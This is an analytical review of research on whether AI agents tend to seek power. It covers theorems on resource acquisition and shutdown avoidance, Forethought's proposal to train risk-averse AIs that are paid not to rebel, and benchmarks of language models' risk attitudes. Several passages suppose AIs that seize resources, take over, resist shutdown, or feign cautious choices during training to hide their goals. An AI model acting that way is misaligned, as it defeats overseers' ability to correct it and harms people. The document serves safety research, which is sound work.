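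Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, model a universe divided into separate regions. At each step, an agent divides its resources among the regions and chooses an action in each one. The resources it puts into a region determine which actions it can take there, and those actions change the region's state and may use up or produce resources. The agent scores each region's final state and follows the plan with the highest sum of scores.

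The agent is indifferent to a region if its score there is the same whatever happens. Suppose it can extract resources from such a region with a plan that pays back whatever it borrows, as solar panels eventually repay the energy used to make them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove two main results:

- If the plan borrows only resources that some optimal strategy leaves idle, then at least one optimal strategy extracts resources from the region.
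- If the extracted resources also allow a better result elsewhere than the agent could get without them, then every optimal strategy extracts resources from the region.

They extend the second result to a region that the agent cares about a little. The agent still takes resources from that region if the gain elsewhere is larger than the most it could lose there. They acknowledge that the mathematics is not difficult and that the agent in the model is unrealistically good at finding the best plan.

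The first result assumes nothing about the goal except indifference, so it also applies to a fixed-proportions agent. It implies only that the agent may take the resources. The second result implies that the agent will take them, provided they are useful. The model already allows for complements, because an action can require two kinds of resource at once. For the agent with 30 processors and 30 GB, a region meets the usefulness condition if it contains memory, but not if it contains only processors.

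Benson-Tilsen and Soares use the model to answer writers who expect powerful AI systems to cooperate with people because trade is profitable. In the model, an agent trades only if trade brings in more than it could get by force or other means. This also holds when the agent needs resources in fixed proportions. The agent with 30 processors and 30 GB could run 12.5 jobs after trading with a neighbour who had 15 GB and no processors, but 15 jobs if it took all the neighbour's memory. It would therefore prefer force if using force reduced that total by less than 2.5 jobs.

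They also reject the argument that a powerful agent would ignore Earth because space contains far more energy. Each square metre of land receives roughly ten million joules of sunlight a day, and the living matter on it stores about ten times as much, so the agent would need a reason to leave this energy unused. A fixed-proportions agent might have one if it already had more energy than it could use with its other inputs. But it would then want more of whatever it was short of, which Earth might also contain.

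### Replacing the sum with a minimum

Fixed proportions can also be part of the goal itself. Suppose the agent cares about the lowest score among its regions instead of the total. Benson-Tilsen and Soares consider only sums, but it is easy to check what happens to their proofs. The first result still holds. So does the second, although its condition becomes harder to meet, because the extra resources must now improve whichever region has the lowest score. (This assumes that the minimum leaves out the region to which the agent is indifferent. Otherwise that region's constant score would act as a cap.)

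Their toy example, the Bit Universe, shows the difference. Each region is a row of bits, and the agent wants 1s. It can burn a bit, which destroys it and yields one unit of energy, or use a unit of energy to change a 0 to a 1. Suppose each region has ten bits, and the agent cares about regions P and Q but not H and starts with no energy. P has eight 1s and two 0s, while Q has three 1s and seven 0s. Whether the agent maximizes the sum or the minimum of the numbers of 1s in P and Q, it does best by burning nine of H's ten bits to turn all nine 0s in P and Q into 1s.

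Now suppose that five of Q's bits were destroyed earlier, leaving three 1s and two 0s. The agent that adds still wants four more 1s, so it burns at least four bits in H. The agent that takes the minimum can't raise the minimum above five, because Q has only five usable bits. It needs only two units of energy, which it can get by burning the two 0s in P. It doesn't need to burn any of H, though by the first result it would do equally well if it burned all of H.

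The two agents differ even more in how they treat a region that they care about. Suppose a workshop scores 10 and a farm scores 100. Stripping the farm would reduce its score to 20 and provide materials that raise the workshop's score to 11. The agent that adds leaves the farm alone, because the total would fall from 110 to 31. The agent that takes the minimum strips it, because the minimum would rise from 10 to 11. If the farm scored 10 and the workshop 100, the agent that takes the minimum would refuse to harm the farm however much the workshop gained, while the agent that adds would harm it for a large enough gain. Taking the minimum therefore fully protects a region while it has the lowest score, but hardly protects it while it scores much higher than the others.

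### What "most" goals favour

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) use Markov decision processes, a standard model in which an agent moves among a finite set of states and receives a reward in each. They don't assume that the agent adds up scores for regions. They define a state's power, roughly, as the most reward an agent could get from then on, averaged over many possible reward functions. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, an agent that is shut down stays in one state forever and expects 1/2, while an agent that can choose between two states and stay in the better one expects 2/3.

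"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" proves that if the options available after one action include a copy of those available after another, with the states relabelled, then the first action is optimal for at least as many reward functions as the second. Since being shut down leaves an agent with only one option, most reward functions favour staying on. The paper also conjectures that agents who care about the distant future will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but this is an extrapolation that the theorems do not prove.

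"Most" here means most of the ways to assign a given set of values to the possible outcomes. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) illustrates this with the video game Pac-Man, in which Pac-Man can be killed by a ghost, eat a cherry or eat an apple, and any of these ends the game. Suppose death is worth 10, the cherry 5 and the apple 0, so that the agent prefers to die. Those three numbers can be assigned to the endings in six ways, and in four of them the best ending is a fruit. For any set of values, at least twice as many assignments favour survival as favour death.

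The same shuffling destroys fixed proportions. Suppose an agent can end up with 0, 1 or 2 left shoes and 0, 1 or 2 right shoes, and its utility is the number of pairs:

| | No right shoes | 1 right shoe | 2 right shoes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No left shoes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 left shoe | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 left shoes | 0 | 1 | 2 |

There are 504 ways to distribute these nine values among the nine bundles. Only three of them ensure that an extra shoe never makes the agent worse off, and only the original has fixed proportions. A typical shuffled agent might like two left shoes best, dislike having a pair, and be fairly satisfied with no shoes.

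Now offer the agent a choice between one pair and a position from which it can later take either two left shoes or two right shoes. The second option leaves more open, and as the theorem implies, more of the 504 functions favour it. It is strictly better under 262 of them and strictly worse under 116, with ties under the other 126. But the agent that wants pairs is one of the 116. (These counts are mine to the extent that they follow from the definitions; neither paper discusses shoes.)

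Turner and Tadepalli allow for cases in which only some goals are possible, and then count only the shuffled goals that belong to the permitted set. If the permitted goals are those with fixed proportions, the only shuffled version of the shoe function that counts is the function itself. It gives the pair a higher value, so the theorem's condition fails. For an agent whose jobs need 2 processors and 3 GB, swapping the inputs gives another permitted goal, in which each job needs 3 processors and 2 GB. An observer who didn't know which of these two agents they faced could correctly conclude that a choice between 20 processors with 30 GB and 30 processors with 20 GB is at least as good for the agent as the first bundle alone, but this shows little tendency to seek power.

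The theorem is more informative if the fixed proportions come from technology and not from the goal. Suppose an agent could run many kinds of job, each needing 2 processors and 3 GB of memory, and nobody knows which kinds it values. Shuffling the values of the jobs doesn't change what they need. Adding processors and memory together makes more results possible, so most of the shuffled goals favour having both, while adding idle processors makes no new results possible. This holds only if the rewards depend on the jobs alone. If holding 30 processors counts as a different state from holding 20, some of the shuffled reward functions will value idle processors for their own sake, and the count of goals that favour more resources will include them.

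### Agents that don't maximise

Turner and Tadepalli also show that their result doesn't require the agent to make optimal choices. They call a decision procedure retargetable if, whenever its settings lead it to choose from a smaller set of outcomes, a fixed change to those settings would lead it to choose from a larger set instead. A procedure that picks an ending at random is trivially retargetable, since it is more likely to pick one of two fruits than one ghost. A procedure that always picks the ghost is not retargetable, because no setting changes its choice.

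Whether a satisficer meets the retargetability condition depends on how it chooses among acceptable options. Suppose the Pac-Man endings are worth 10, 5 and 0, and any ending worth at least 5 is acceptable. A satisficer that picks at random from the acceptable endings is never more likely to die than to survive, whichever ending gets which value. One that takes the first acceptable ending it finds, and always checks the ghost first, dies under four of the six assignments of values. These results follow from the definition of retargetability, and they show that search order can reverse the tendency to survive.

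Search order also determined how many free processors an agent would hold when its memory limited it to ten jobs. If that agent instead picks at random among all holdings from 20 to 30,000 processors, it has about a 90 per cent chance of holding more than 3,000.

Turner and Tadepalli expect more useful training methods to be more retargetable, because a method that can train an AI for many tasks can also steer it towards many outcomes. This is plausible for training methods in general, but it would apply less to a developer who could reliably restrict training to capped or fixed-proportions goals. The theorems don't show whether anyone could do that.

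### When more options are worth having

Christian Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* uses a more general model, in which an agent chooses among positions that each make certain lotteries available. A lottery is a set of outcomes with a probability for each. Tarsney represents ignorance about the agent's goals by giving it a random utility function. He assumes that no outcome is more likely than another to be the one the agent values, that no utility function is ruled out in advance, and that there is no chance the agent values all outcomes equally.

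Tarsney defines four ways in which one position can give more power than another. Under inclusion, the more powerful position offers every lottery the other does and at least one more. Under interiority, the agent in the more powerful position must also be able to take any lottery the other position offers and shift a little probability from any outcome to any other. The other two definitions are the same except that they allow relabelling, much as Turner and colleagues do.

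His Proposition 1 concerns a choice between two positions, where the one with more power offers every lottery the other does and at least one more. A random agent is more likely to choose the position with more power, but it isn't certain to. Adding a lottery can't reduce the best expected utility available, and some utility function always ranks the new lottery strictly above all the old ones. A random agent has some chance of having such a function. Otherwise the two positions are equally good, and the agent chooses either with equal probability. Suppose each outcome specifies both how many jobs run and how many processors the agent holds. Ten idle processors then make new outcomes available, and a random agent is more likely than not to take them. But an agent known to care only about completed jobs is indifferent, and it would accept no risk to get the processors.

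Proposition 2 is a stronger result: if a position gives more power in the sense of interiority, a random agent will choose it with probability 1. This is because an agent with any preference between outcomes can do better by shifting some probability from a worse outcome to a better one. The result also applies to fixed-proportions and capped objectives, as long as they don't value all outcomes equally. But interiority is very demanding. If the agent can already guarantee that it runs ten jobs, no new position can extend its lotteries in every direction, because a probability can't rise above 1. The proposition therefore applies only when every outcome has some chance of happening whatever the agent does. This is true of the agent with one bounded task and machines that might fail, which already had a reason to want a reserve.

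Gallow objects that if power means the ability to pursue one's ends without sacrificing anything, then it is trivially useful. Tarsney replies that his results also bear on what an agent would give up for power. An agent that gains in the sense of interiority will accept at least a small risk of a bad outcome for the chance of a more powerful position. He also argues that power in these senses includes more familiar aims, such as survival and free information. He is more cautious about money, energy and computing power, because the claim that they help with every end requires a good deal of idealisation. Ends that require resources in fixed proportions are one reason for that caution.

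He also proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what random agents will choose. Suppose there are ten outcomes. One position lets the agent rule out any one outcome and leaves the other nine equally likely. Another lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/4 and leaves each of the others at 1/12. An agent that is happy with nine of the outcomes prefers the first position, where it is certain to be satisfied. An agent that is happy with only one prefers the second, where it has a 1/4 chance instead of 1/9. Perfect complements can make an agent hard to please, since a shortage of any one input can spoil an outcome. A low cap can make an agent easy to please, so the two kinds of agent could want different kinds of power.

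### Some power or a catastrophic amount

Gallow starts from the same kind of ignorance and also finds tendencies rather than guarantees. Even if an agent's basic desires are random, instrumental rationality biases it towards choices that leave less to chance and towards preserving its desires. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, reports that Gallow also finds some tendency to preserve options, but argues that disempowering humanity might not preserve them, since the agent would have fewer others to interact with.

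The best reply is that even a bias towards seeking power may be bad enough. Tarsney remarks that a 50 per cent chance that the first superintelligent agent seeks power would be more than enough to worry about. He also thinks his results have more predictive value if an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Nearly every expected-utility maximiser would want such power unless its prospects are already very good or seeking power requires giving up a great deal. An uncapped fixed-proportions agent would want it to increase all its inputs together, but an agent capped at ten jobs has very little to gain if it is already almost sure of reaching ten.

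Thorstad's own objection concerns the amount of power that an agent would seek. He separates three claims:

- Certain things would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
- A wide range of agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- They would be likely to pursue them to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

He thinks that arguments for catastrophic risk need the last claim but often support only the weaker ones. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about countries. A state that seeks power won't necessarily destroy all its competitors, since it may care at least modestly about the people who live in them.

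The extension of the second result in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model suggests in reply that modest concern for people may not stop an agent from seizing resources when the gains are large. Suppose an agent values each job at 1 and the disempowerment of humanity at minus a million. It wouldn't seize the world's resources to run ten thousand more jobs, but it would to run two million more. Thorstad calls this kind of problem "rapid swamping" and asks for evidence that developers will build agents with such goals. Perfect complements don't prevent swamping if all the inputs can grow together, but a cap of ten jobs does, because the agent can never gain more than 10 from anything it seizes, whether it wants the resources for more jobs or as a reserve. Even a small aversion to harming people could then be enough to stop it, if the objective includes that aversion.

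Thorstad also objects more generally to counting shuffled goals. He argues that an agent acts on the goals it has, so we learn little about what it will do by counting the other ways to arrange them. For example, he values helping an old lady across the street far more than robbing her. Adding blackmail and murder to his options increases the number of arrangements under which he would commit a crime, but it doesn't make him more likely to commit one. He adds that designers could exploit the counting argument by replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can enter but never leave. Most shuffled goals would then favour going to Dreamland. If that seems absurd because a sensible agent would regard Dreamland as another form of shutdown, then the original argument about shutdown is doubtful too.

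Training may miss its target, so developers need to consider goals other than the one they intended. But a near miss is unlikely to be a random shuffle. A developer who aims for min(c/2, m/3, 10) is more likely to get an agent that treats the inputs as slightly substitutable, ignores the cap on some tasks, or also likes having spare processors. Each of these errors would give the agent a reason to acquire more resources, so concern is still justified, but because of how training fails rather than the number of possible goals.

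### What the objective leaves out

The discussion so far assumes that the objective includes the right things. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a person who cares about several attributes of the world but gives a robot an objective that includes only some of them. The attributes compete for limited resources, so past a certain point the robot can raise one only by lowering another. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the objective always increases when any included attribute does, and the robot eventually settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible level.

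The robot lowers every omitted attribute to its minimum, because if one were any higher, the robot could lower it and use the freed resources to raise a listed attribute. The paper also proves that if the person's utility becomes unacceptable when any attribute falls far enough, and at least one omitted attribute can fall that far, the person's utility ends up below any given level.

A minimum doesn't meet their condition, because raising one listed attribute alone may not increase it. But the result about omitted attributes still holds when the robot can raise all the listed ones together. The robot can lower an omitted attribute and divide the freed resources among all the listed ones, which raises the minimum.

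Their example is a system that recommends content. The designer cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and adds up the four. Limited attention and space mean that the squares of the four numbers can add up to at most 100. The table assumes that none of the four can fall below zero, and shows the result under several objectives. (The figures follow from the formulas, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell don't consider minimums or caps.)

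| Objective | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Designer's total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sum or minimum of all four | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| Sum or minimum of the first three | 5.8 | 5.8 | 5.8 | 0 | 17.3 |
| Sum or minimum of the first two | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 |
| Sum of the first two, revenue at most 3 | 3 | 9.5 | 0 | 0 | 12.5 |
| Minimum of the first two, revenue at most 3 | 3 | 3 or more | any | any | 6 to 19.5 |
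| Minimum of the first two, capped at 5 | 5 or more | 5 or more | any | any | 10 to 20 |

In the first three rows, it makes no difference whether the system adds the listed attributes or takes their minimum. Taking the minimum guarantees that revenue and engagement rise together, but they rise at the expense of diversity and well-being. If the list is complete, taking the minimum protects everything the designer cares about.

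The last three rows show the effect of a limit. If revenue can't exceed 3, the system that maximizes the sum of revenue and engagement puts everything else into engagement. The system that maximizes the smaller of the two gains nothing from engagement above 3, so resources can remain for diversity and well-being. A cap of 5 has a similar effect. But this system is indifferent to diversity and well-being, so if diversity falls to zero by accident, the system has no reason to restore it. If it also has to guard against failures in revenue or engagement, it may take resources from diversity and well-being to build up a reserve.

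Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two remedies. The first is to require the robot to keep every omitted attribute at its current level. This works in the model but is hard in practice, because designers may not know what they have omitted. The second is for the person to update the objective regularly so that it lists whatever they currently care about most at the margin. If the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough between updates, each step can be an improvement. An objective that takes the minimum of its attributes has a similar effect without updates, since the attribute with the lowest value always matters most, but only among the attributes it lists. The second remedy also requires the robot to let the person change its objective.

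## An AI trained to be risk-averse in resources

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's remedies depend on someone working out what the objective should include. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) assumes that developers may fail at this and end up with an AI that wants something like paperclips. As an extra line of defence, it proposes training AIs to be risk-averse in resources, whatever else they want, so that they would prefer a small payment they could count on to a risky attempt to take everything. People could then pay them not to rebel.

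### Constant absolute risk aversion

The recommended utility function has constant absolute risk aversion (CARA):

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw)

Here w is the AI's wealth in dollars, including the present value of its future payments, and α sets how quickly returns diminish. With α = 0.01, utility is 0 at $0, 0.63 at $100 and 0.993 at $500. Utility keeps rising with wealth but is bounded above by 1, because e^(−αw) approaches zero but stays positive. Owning the whole universe is therefore worth only slightly more to this AI than having $500.

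The risk aversion is "constant" because it doesn't depend on how rich the AI already is. If the AI has wealth w and gains x, its utility is 1 − e^(−αw) × e^(−αx). The factor e^(−αw) is the same for every option, so it never changes which option is best. An AI with a million dollars accepts the same bets as an AI with one dollar. Forethought counts this as an advantage because the AI doesn't become bolder as it earns money, and because trainers can tell which choice to reward without knowing how wealthy the AI thinks it is.

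### The price of cooperation

Suppose the AI thinks that a rebellion has a 50 per cent chance of winning it everything and otherwise leaves it with nothing. If it cooperates, people have promised it x dollars, but it thinks there is only a 51 per cent chance that they will pay. With α = 0.01, it cooperates if

0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)) > 0.50

which requires x to be more than 100 × ln 51, or $393.18. Forethought rounds this up to $394. If the AI discounts future payments at 10 per cent a year, a wage of about 10 cents a day is worth that much. More generally, if p is the probability of payment and q the probability of a successful rebellion, the offer must exceed

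(1/α) × ln(p/(p − q))

An AI that is 99 per cent sure of payment would cooperate for about $70. If p is no greater than q, a large enough prize from rebellion outweighs any offer.

With α = 0.000001, the required offer is 10,000 times larger, which Forethought rounds to about $3.94 million, or roughly $1,000 a day. This AI is almost risk-neutral about small sums. It is roughly indifferent between $1,000 for certain and an even chance of $2,001 or nothing. Forethought argues that a superintelligent worker would be worth far more than $1,000 a day, so developers could aim for any α in a wide range and miss by a lot without losing the benefit.

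Diminishing returns alone would not make cooperation this cheap. The next table shows the offer needed to outweigh a 50 per cent chance of everything, taking "everything" to be worth $10^20 for illustration. The last column is for an AI that gives the promise a 51 per cent chance. The capped agent is the one from earlier sections that wants ten jobs, each of which costs $5. (Forethought discusses the linear and CARA cases, and the other rows follow from the formulas.)

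| Utility function | Offer if payment is certain | Offer if payment has a 51% chance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear, w | half of everything | 98% of everything |
| Square root, √w | a quarter of everything | 96% of everything |
| Logarithmic, ln(1 + w) | $10 billion | 41% of everything |
| Capped, min(w/5, 10) | $25 | $49 |
| CARA, α = 0.01 | $69 | $393 |

The logarithmic agent has strongly diminishing returns, but its utility has no upper limit, so a large enough prize can still tempt it. The capped and CARA agents are cheap to satisfy because no prize can be worth much more to them than a modest payment. However, the capped agent gains nothing from money beyond $50, while the CARA agent always prefers another dollar.

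### An AI that is too risk-averse

A higher α makes rebellion even less attractive, but it can also lead the AI to steal. In Forethought's example, an AI can either cooperate for a 51 per cent chance of $394 or steal $10 with a 99 per cent chance of success. With α = 0.01, cooperating has an expected utility of 0.50 and stealing 0.09. The AI prefers stealing once α exceeds about 0.072, which is only about seven times higher.

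A larger payment doesn't solve this. At α = 0.1, stealing the $10 has an expected utility of 0.63, while a promise that the AI thinks has a 51 per cent chance of being kept has an expected utility of at most 0.51, however large the payment. People would have to make the promise more believable.

### Gambles and bundles

Combining this kind of risk aversion with fixed proportions shows what it changes. Take the agent whose jobs each need 2 processors and 3 GB of memory, and suppose its utility is

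1 − e^(−0.05 × min(c/2, m/3))

If a processor and a gigabyte each cost $1, a job costs $5, so this agent has CARA in wealth with α = 0.01. As with the square root of Leontief utility, the agent ranks bundles as an ordinary Leontief agent does and differs only in its choices between gambles. Given a choice between ten jobs for certain and an even chance of 25 jobs or none, the ordinary agent gambles, while this one takes the ten jobs.

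Fixed proportions produce some risk aversion on their own. If the ordinary Leontief agent has 30 GB and can't trade, it prefers 20 processors for certain to an even chance of 10 or 30, because the certain option lets it run ten jobs and the gamble lets it run either five or ten. But if the memory varies along with the processors, the gamble gives it five jobs or fifteen, and it is indifferent between the gamble and a certain ten. A successful rebellion would bring in every input at once, so fixed proportions don't make rebelling less attractive.

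The agent's α in dollars also depends on prices. If both prices double, a job costs $10, α falls to 0.005, and the offer needed to prevent a rebellion rises from $393 to $786. An AI that wants jobs rather than dollars can therefore have constant risk aversion in money only while prices stay the same. This is a small problem if developers follow Forethought's advice to pay tens or even thousands of times the minimum.

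The form of payment matters too. Forethought suggests paying in money or computing power, or in general whatever the AI could use most flexibly for its own goals, subject to vetting. A Leontief agent that is short of memory and can't trade would give up nothing for a payment in processors.

### Why not aim for indifference?

Forethought concedes that these AIs would still prefer more resources to fewer, and that it may well be better to create AIs that don't care about acquiring them. But the drive to acquire resources may be very hard to prevent, because almost any goal gives an AI some use for them and many training tasks reward acquiring them. Forethought would therefore rather shape the drive. Leaving some of it also has an advantage, because people can't get an AI to cooperate by offering it resources if it has no use for them.

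Forethought points out that diminishing returns don't by themselves make a rich AI stop working for more money. With α = 0.01, the dollar that takes the AI from $1,000 to $1,001 adds about 1/20,000 as much utility as the one that takes it from $10 to $11. But this difference only describes the AI's preferences between gambles. It doesn't determine how hard the AI will work for the next dollar, unless effort itself lowers its utility. In earlier sections, a small loss of utility for each unit acquired was often enough to stop an agent. Humans mind the effort, but Forethought hopes to train AIs that don't, so that they work equally hard at $10 and at $1,000.

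That would keep the AI useful, but it would also remove one reason for it to stop accumulating resources. A CARA agent that doesn't mind effort will take every safe profit it can find, however rich it is. Forethought replies that an AI extremely reluctant to invest in risky assets would find it nearly impossible to build up a fortune. But safe assets also earn interest, so this reluctance slows the growth of the AI's wealth without capping it.

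### What the training does to final values

Developers could avoid real payments by training the AI to care about points on a scoreboard. Forethought advises against this because the AI might care about points and paperclips separately. It could then be risk-averse about points and still rebel to make paperclips. Resources are different because the AI needs them to make paperclips.

The argument starts with an AI that values only paperclips and is risk-neutral about them. The AI correctly believes that each extra unit of resources makes one extra paperclip, and it chooses whatever it believes will best serve its values. It must therefore be risk-neutral about resources. If training makes it risk-averse about resources, then its values, its beliefs or the way it chooses must have changed. An AI with false beliefs or irrational habits would do badly on its other training tasks, so Forethought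 conjectures that the AI's values are the most likely to change. The AI might still want paperclips, but in a way that makes it risk-averse about resources.

An AI that needs resources in fixed proportions could appear risk-averse in money without being risk-averse about its actual goal. Suppose (this example isn't Forethought's) that an AI wants to run as many jobs as possible and is risk-neutral about jobs. Jobs need processors and memory in a fixed ratio, and the AI's memory is rationed to 30 GB, which is enough for only twenty processors. If money can buy processors but not memory, the AI will prefer a guaranteed sum that buys twenty processors to a gamble on a larger sum, because it knows that any more processors would be useless. It will therefore pass a test of risk aversion in money. But a takeover would end the rationing, and the AI would then no longer appear cautious. To detect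 such an AI, testers would have to offer it prizes that include every resource it might need.

An AI could also choose safe options during training to protect its real goals. Forethought acknowledges that this would defeat the method if the AI already valued vast resources. It hopes that risk aversion is simple enough for an AI to learn before it can deceive its trainers this way, but admits that this is speculation.

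### Whether the AI would keep these preferences

Forethought argues that a sophisticated AI would have no reason to abandon CARA preferences, even though preferring a 51 per cent chance of $394 to a 50 per cent chance of the universe seems foolish. A CARA agent maximises expected utility, so nobody can exploit it by leading it around a circle of trades, unlike Omohundro's driver, whose preferences run in a circle between Memphis, New York and Chicago.

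Another argument against risk aversion is that gambles average out over many repetitions, so many risk-averse agents would accept a long series of favourable gambles even though they would reject each one alone. A CARA agent would not, because its value for a set of independent gambles is the sum of its values for each. With α = 0.01, it values an even chance of $100 or nothing at about $38, so it prefers a guaranteed $40. It values a hundred such gambles at about $3,800, so it prefers a guaranteed $4,000, although the gambles would pay more than that about 97 per cent of the time. The same reasoning applies to many copies of an AI that each face one gamble.

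This is a good reply to the claim that the preferences are inconsistent. It also shows how strange those preferences are, and an AI that only approximates CARA might not stick to them in a case like the hundred gambles.

More worryingly, utility under these preferences is bounded above but not below. In another of Forethought's examples, an AI likes blue paperclips and hates red ones, with α = 0.01 per paperclip. It would give up a near-certainty of any number of blue paperclips to avoid a one in 100 million chance of 2,000 red ones. Such an AI might seem to have a strong reason to take over the world to prevent disasters.

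Forethought answers that a payment can make a disaster less bad by the AI's standards. If the AI can spend $394 on making 394 blue paperclips, the disaster becomes about 98 per cent less bad. The AI therefore prefers a slightly higher chance of making the disaster less bad to a slightly lower chance of preventing it. But this works only if the AI still receives its payment and can spend it when disaster strikes. If an enemy would destroy whatever the AI made, extra resources for defence could be worth far more to it than a wage. It would then have a much stronger motive for keeping reserves than the one a bounded task can create.

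### An AI that expects to win

The scheme fails if the AI thinks a rebellion is more likely to succeed than people are to pay. Suppose it is certain of receiving a wage with a present value of $800. That gives it a utility of 0.9997, so it rebels only if its chance of success is above 99.97 per cent. If it is only 99 per cent sure of the wage, it rebels if its chance of success is above about 99 per cent. Whether a very powerful AI behaves well is therefore likely to depend mainly on how far it trusts people to pay, and raising the wage will hardly help.

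Forethought accepts that extremely powerful AIs might be this confident. It expects less confident AIs to exist first, possibly the same AIs at an earlier stage of training. The less confident AIs might suspect that an apparent chance to rebel was a test. People could pay them to reveal that they were misaligned, and to do safety research that would help align their successors.

A reader of Forethought's newsletter worried that risk-averse AIs would wait until they were sure to win, so people would never see a failed attempt that might serve as a warning. The reply was that an AI that revealed its misalignment for money would also serve as a warning, without the damage. Such a confession would be safer than a failed attempt, but it might persuade fewer people. A government could more easily dismiss an AI that took $1,000 in a laboratory than one that had tried to seize power. Developers might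 also retrain the AI until it stopped accepting deals, which could make it better at hiding its goals.

### How current models treat gambles

*Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026), from the research organisation Rethink Priorities, tested language models on hypothetical choices between a sure amount and a gamble with two equally likely payoffs. In one experiment, the gamble paid either half or one and a half times its average value, which ranged from $10 to $10 million. The table shows how much of that average the models would give up to avoid the gamble. The CARA rows are calculated from the formula for comparison.

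| | Average of $10 | Average of $10 million |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | about 8% |
| Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash | about 5% | about 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | about 10% | about 24% |
| CARA, α = 0.01 | 1% | 50% |
| CARA, α = 0.000001 | 0% | 43% |

These four models become more cautious as the stakes rise, but far less than either version of Forethought's AI. At $10 million, Opus 5 behaves roughly like an agent with logarithmic utility and no other wealth, which would give up 13 per cent. If it treated takeover the same way, modest payments would not be enough. But this extrapolates very far from hypothetical bets, and Mikaelson and colleagues didn't test small chances of enormous gains.

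They also found that most newer models choose whatever has the highest average payoff more often than their predecessors did. This seems to be because newer models pay less attention to the details of the situation, and not because older ones couldn't do the arithmetic. Opus 5 is an exception. When a gamble was for tokens, it accepted a sure 9.1 tokens in place of an average of 10 for itself, but only 8 when choosing for a person. Its answers also varied more with the wording than those of three other leading models. (The text calls it the most stable of them, but the figures show the reverse.)

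A cautious choice doesn't necessarily indicate diminishing returns. In one scenario, Opus 5 could either make 14 of every 100 decisions without human review or take a gamble with equal chances of making 80 or 10. It chose the 14 and explained that it didn't value independence for its own sake. If that explanation is accurate, the choice is closer to indifference than to risk aversion, though models' explanations are often unreliable. Mikaelson and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't separate a model's attitude to risk from how much use it has for more resources. They left Opus 5's successor, Opus 5.5, out of their main analysis because it refused so many questions.

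Other studies measure different things, so their results are hard to compare. In a betting game, *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) found that some GPT and Gemini models were more risk-averse than people, while Claude and DeepSeek were less so. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) separates a model's estimate of how risky a situation is from its decision about what to do. A model that seems risk-averse might only be overestimating the danger, in which case training it to judge danger better would make it take more risks.

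Forethought's plan depends on risk aversion carrying over from small prizes to enormous ones, since developers can't afford to train on those. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to choose cautiously at low stakes and then tested it at astronomically high ones. Forethought reports that, with several training methods, the caution carried over substantially but imperfectly. The choices were hypothetical, and nobody can safely test a model by giving it a real chance to take over.

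For larger models, Forethought suggests training on prizes below $1,000 and testing on prizes up to $100,000. This would be a good test for an AI with α = 0.01, which is very risk-averse at $100,000, but much less informative for one with α = 0.000001. Offered an even chance of $50,000 or $150,000, that AI would give up only about 1 per cent of the average prize to avoid the gamble, so testers could easily mistake it for a risk-neutral AI that would need half the universe.

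## Agents trained to keep several needs in balance

An AI that is risk-averse in resources still takes another dollar whenever it can do so without risk. A homeostatic objective can make an agent refuse that dollar, because the agent scores lower for having too much as well as too little. Researchers have built agents and tests around such objectives, so there is some evidence on whether trained systems stop when they have enough.

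### Target ranges and diminishing returns

Homeostasis is the biologists' name for the way an organism keeps conditions such as temperature and hydration stable. Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, treat it as a model for safer AI objectives and distinguish two shapes of utility function:

- For a bounded need, such as body heat, utility rises to a peak and then falls. Excess is penalised because it damages the need itself. Someone who is freezing benefits from more heat, but too much heat is also dangerous.
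- For an unbounded instrumental objective, such as money, utility keeps rising, but each extra unit adds less than the one before.

A simple way to combine several bounded needs is to subtract the squared distance of each from its target:

u = −Σ (targetᵢ − actualᵢ)²

Being four units off target in one need carries a penalty of 16, while being two units off in each of two needs carries a penalty of only 8. The agent therefore reduces its penalty most by working on the need furthest from its target, much as a Leontief agent works on its limiting input. Unlike the Leontief agent, it also tries to get rid of any excess.

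Whether a target range prevents hoarding depends on what it applies to. An agent with a target range for its number of processors turns down extra ones, but an agent with a target range for room temperature may well want spare heaters, stored fuel and a second power supply. Those resources are instrumental, so only diminishing returns limit how much of them the agent wants, and diminishing returns needn't impose a ceiling.

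Like the utility of the AI that assigned negative utility to red paperclips, this formula has no lower limit, so it can even strengthen the motive to keep reserves. A 1 in 100 chance of being 50 units off target carries an expected penalty of 25 (0.01 × 50²), the same as being five units off for certain (5²).

The developer also has to set the right target. If a job needs eight processors but the developer sets the range at four to six, the agent will discard processors it needs. If no action can reach the target, the agent may keep trying at the expense of its other needs. Other people could also control what the agent works on by pushing one of its variables out of range. And a homeostatic agent that stops acquiring resources once it has enough may lose to rivals that keep acquiring them, which is the competitive pressure that Miller and colleagues describe.

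### A smooth version of the minimum

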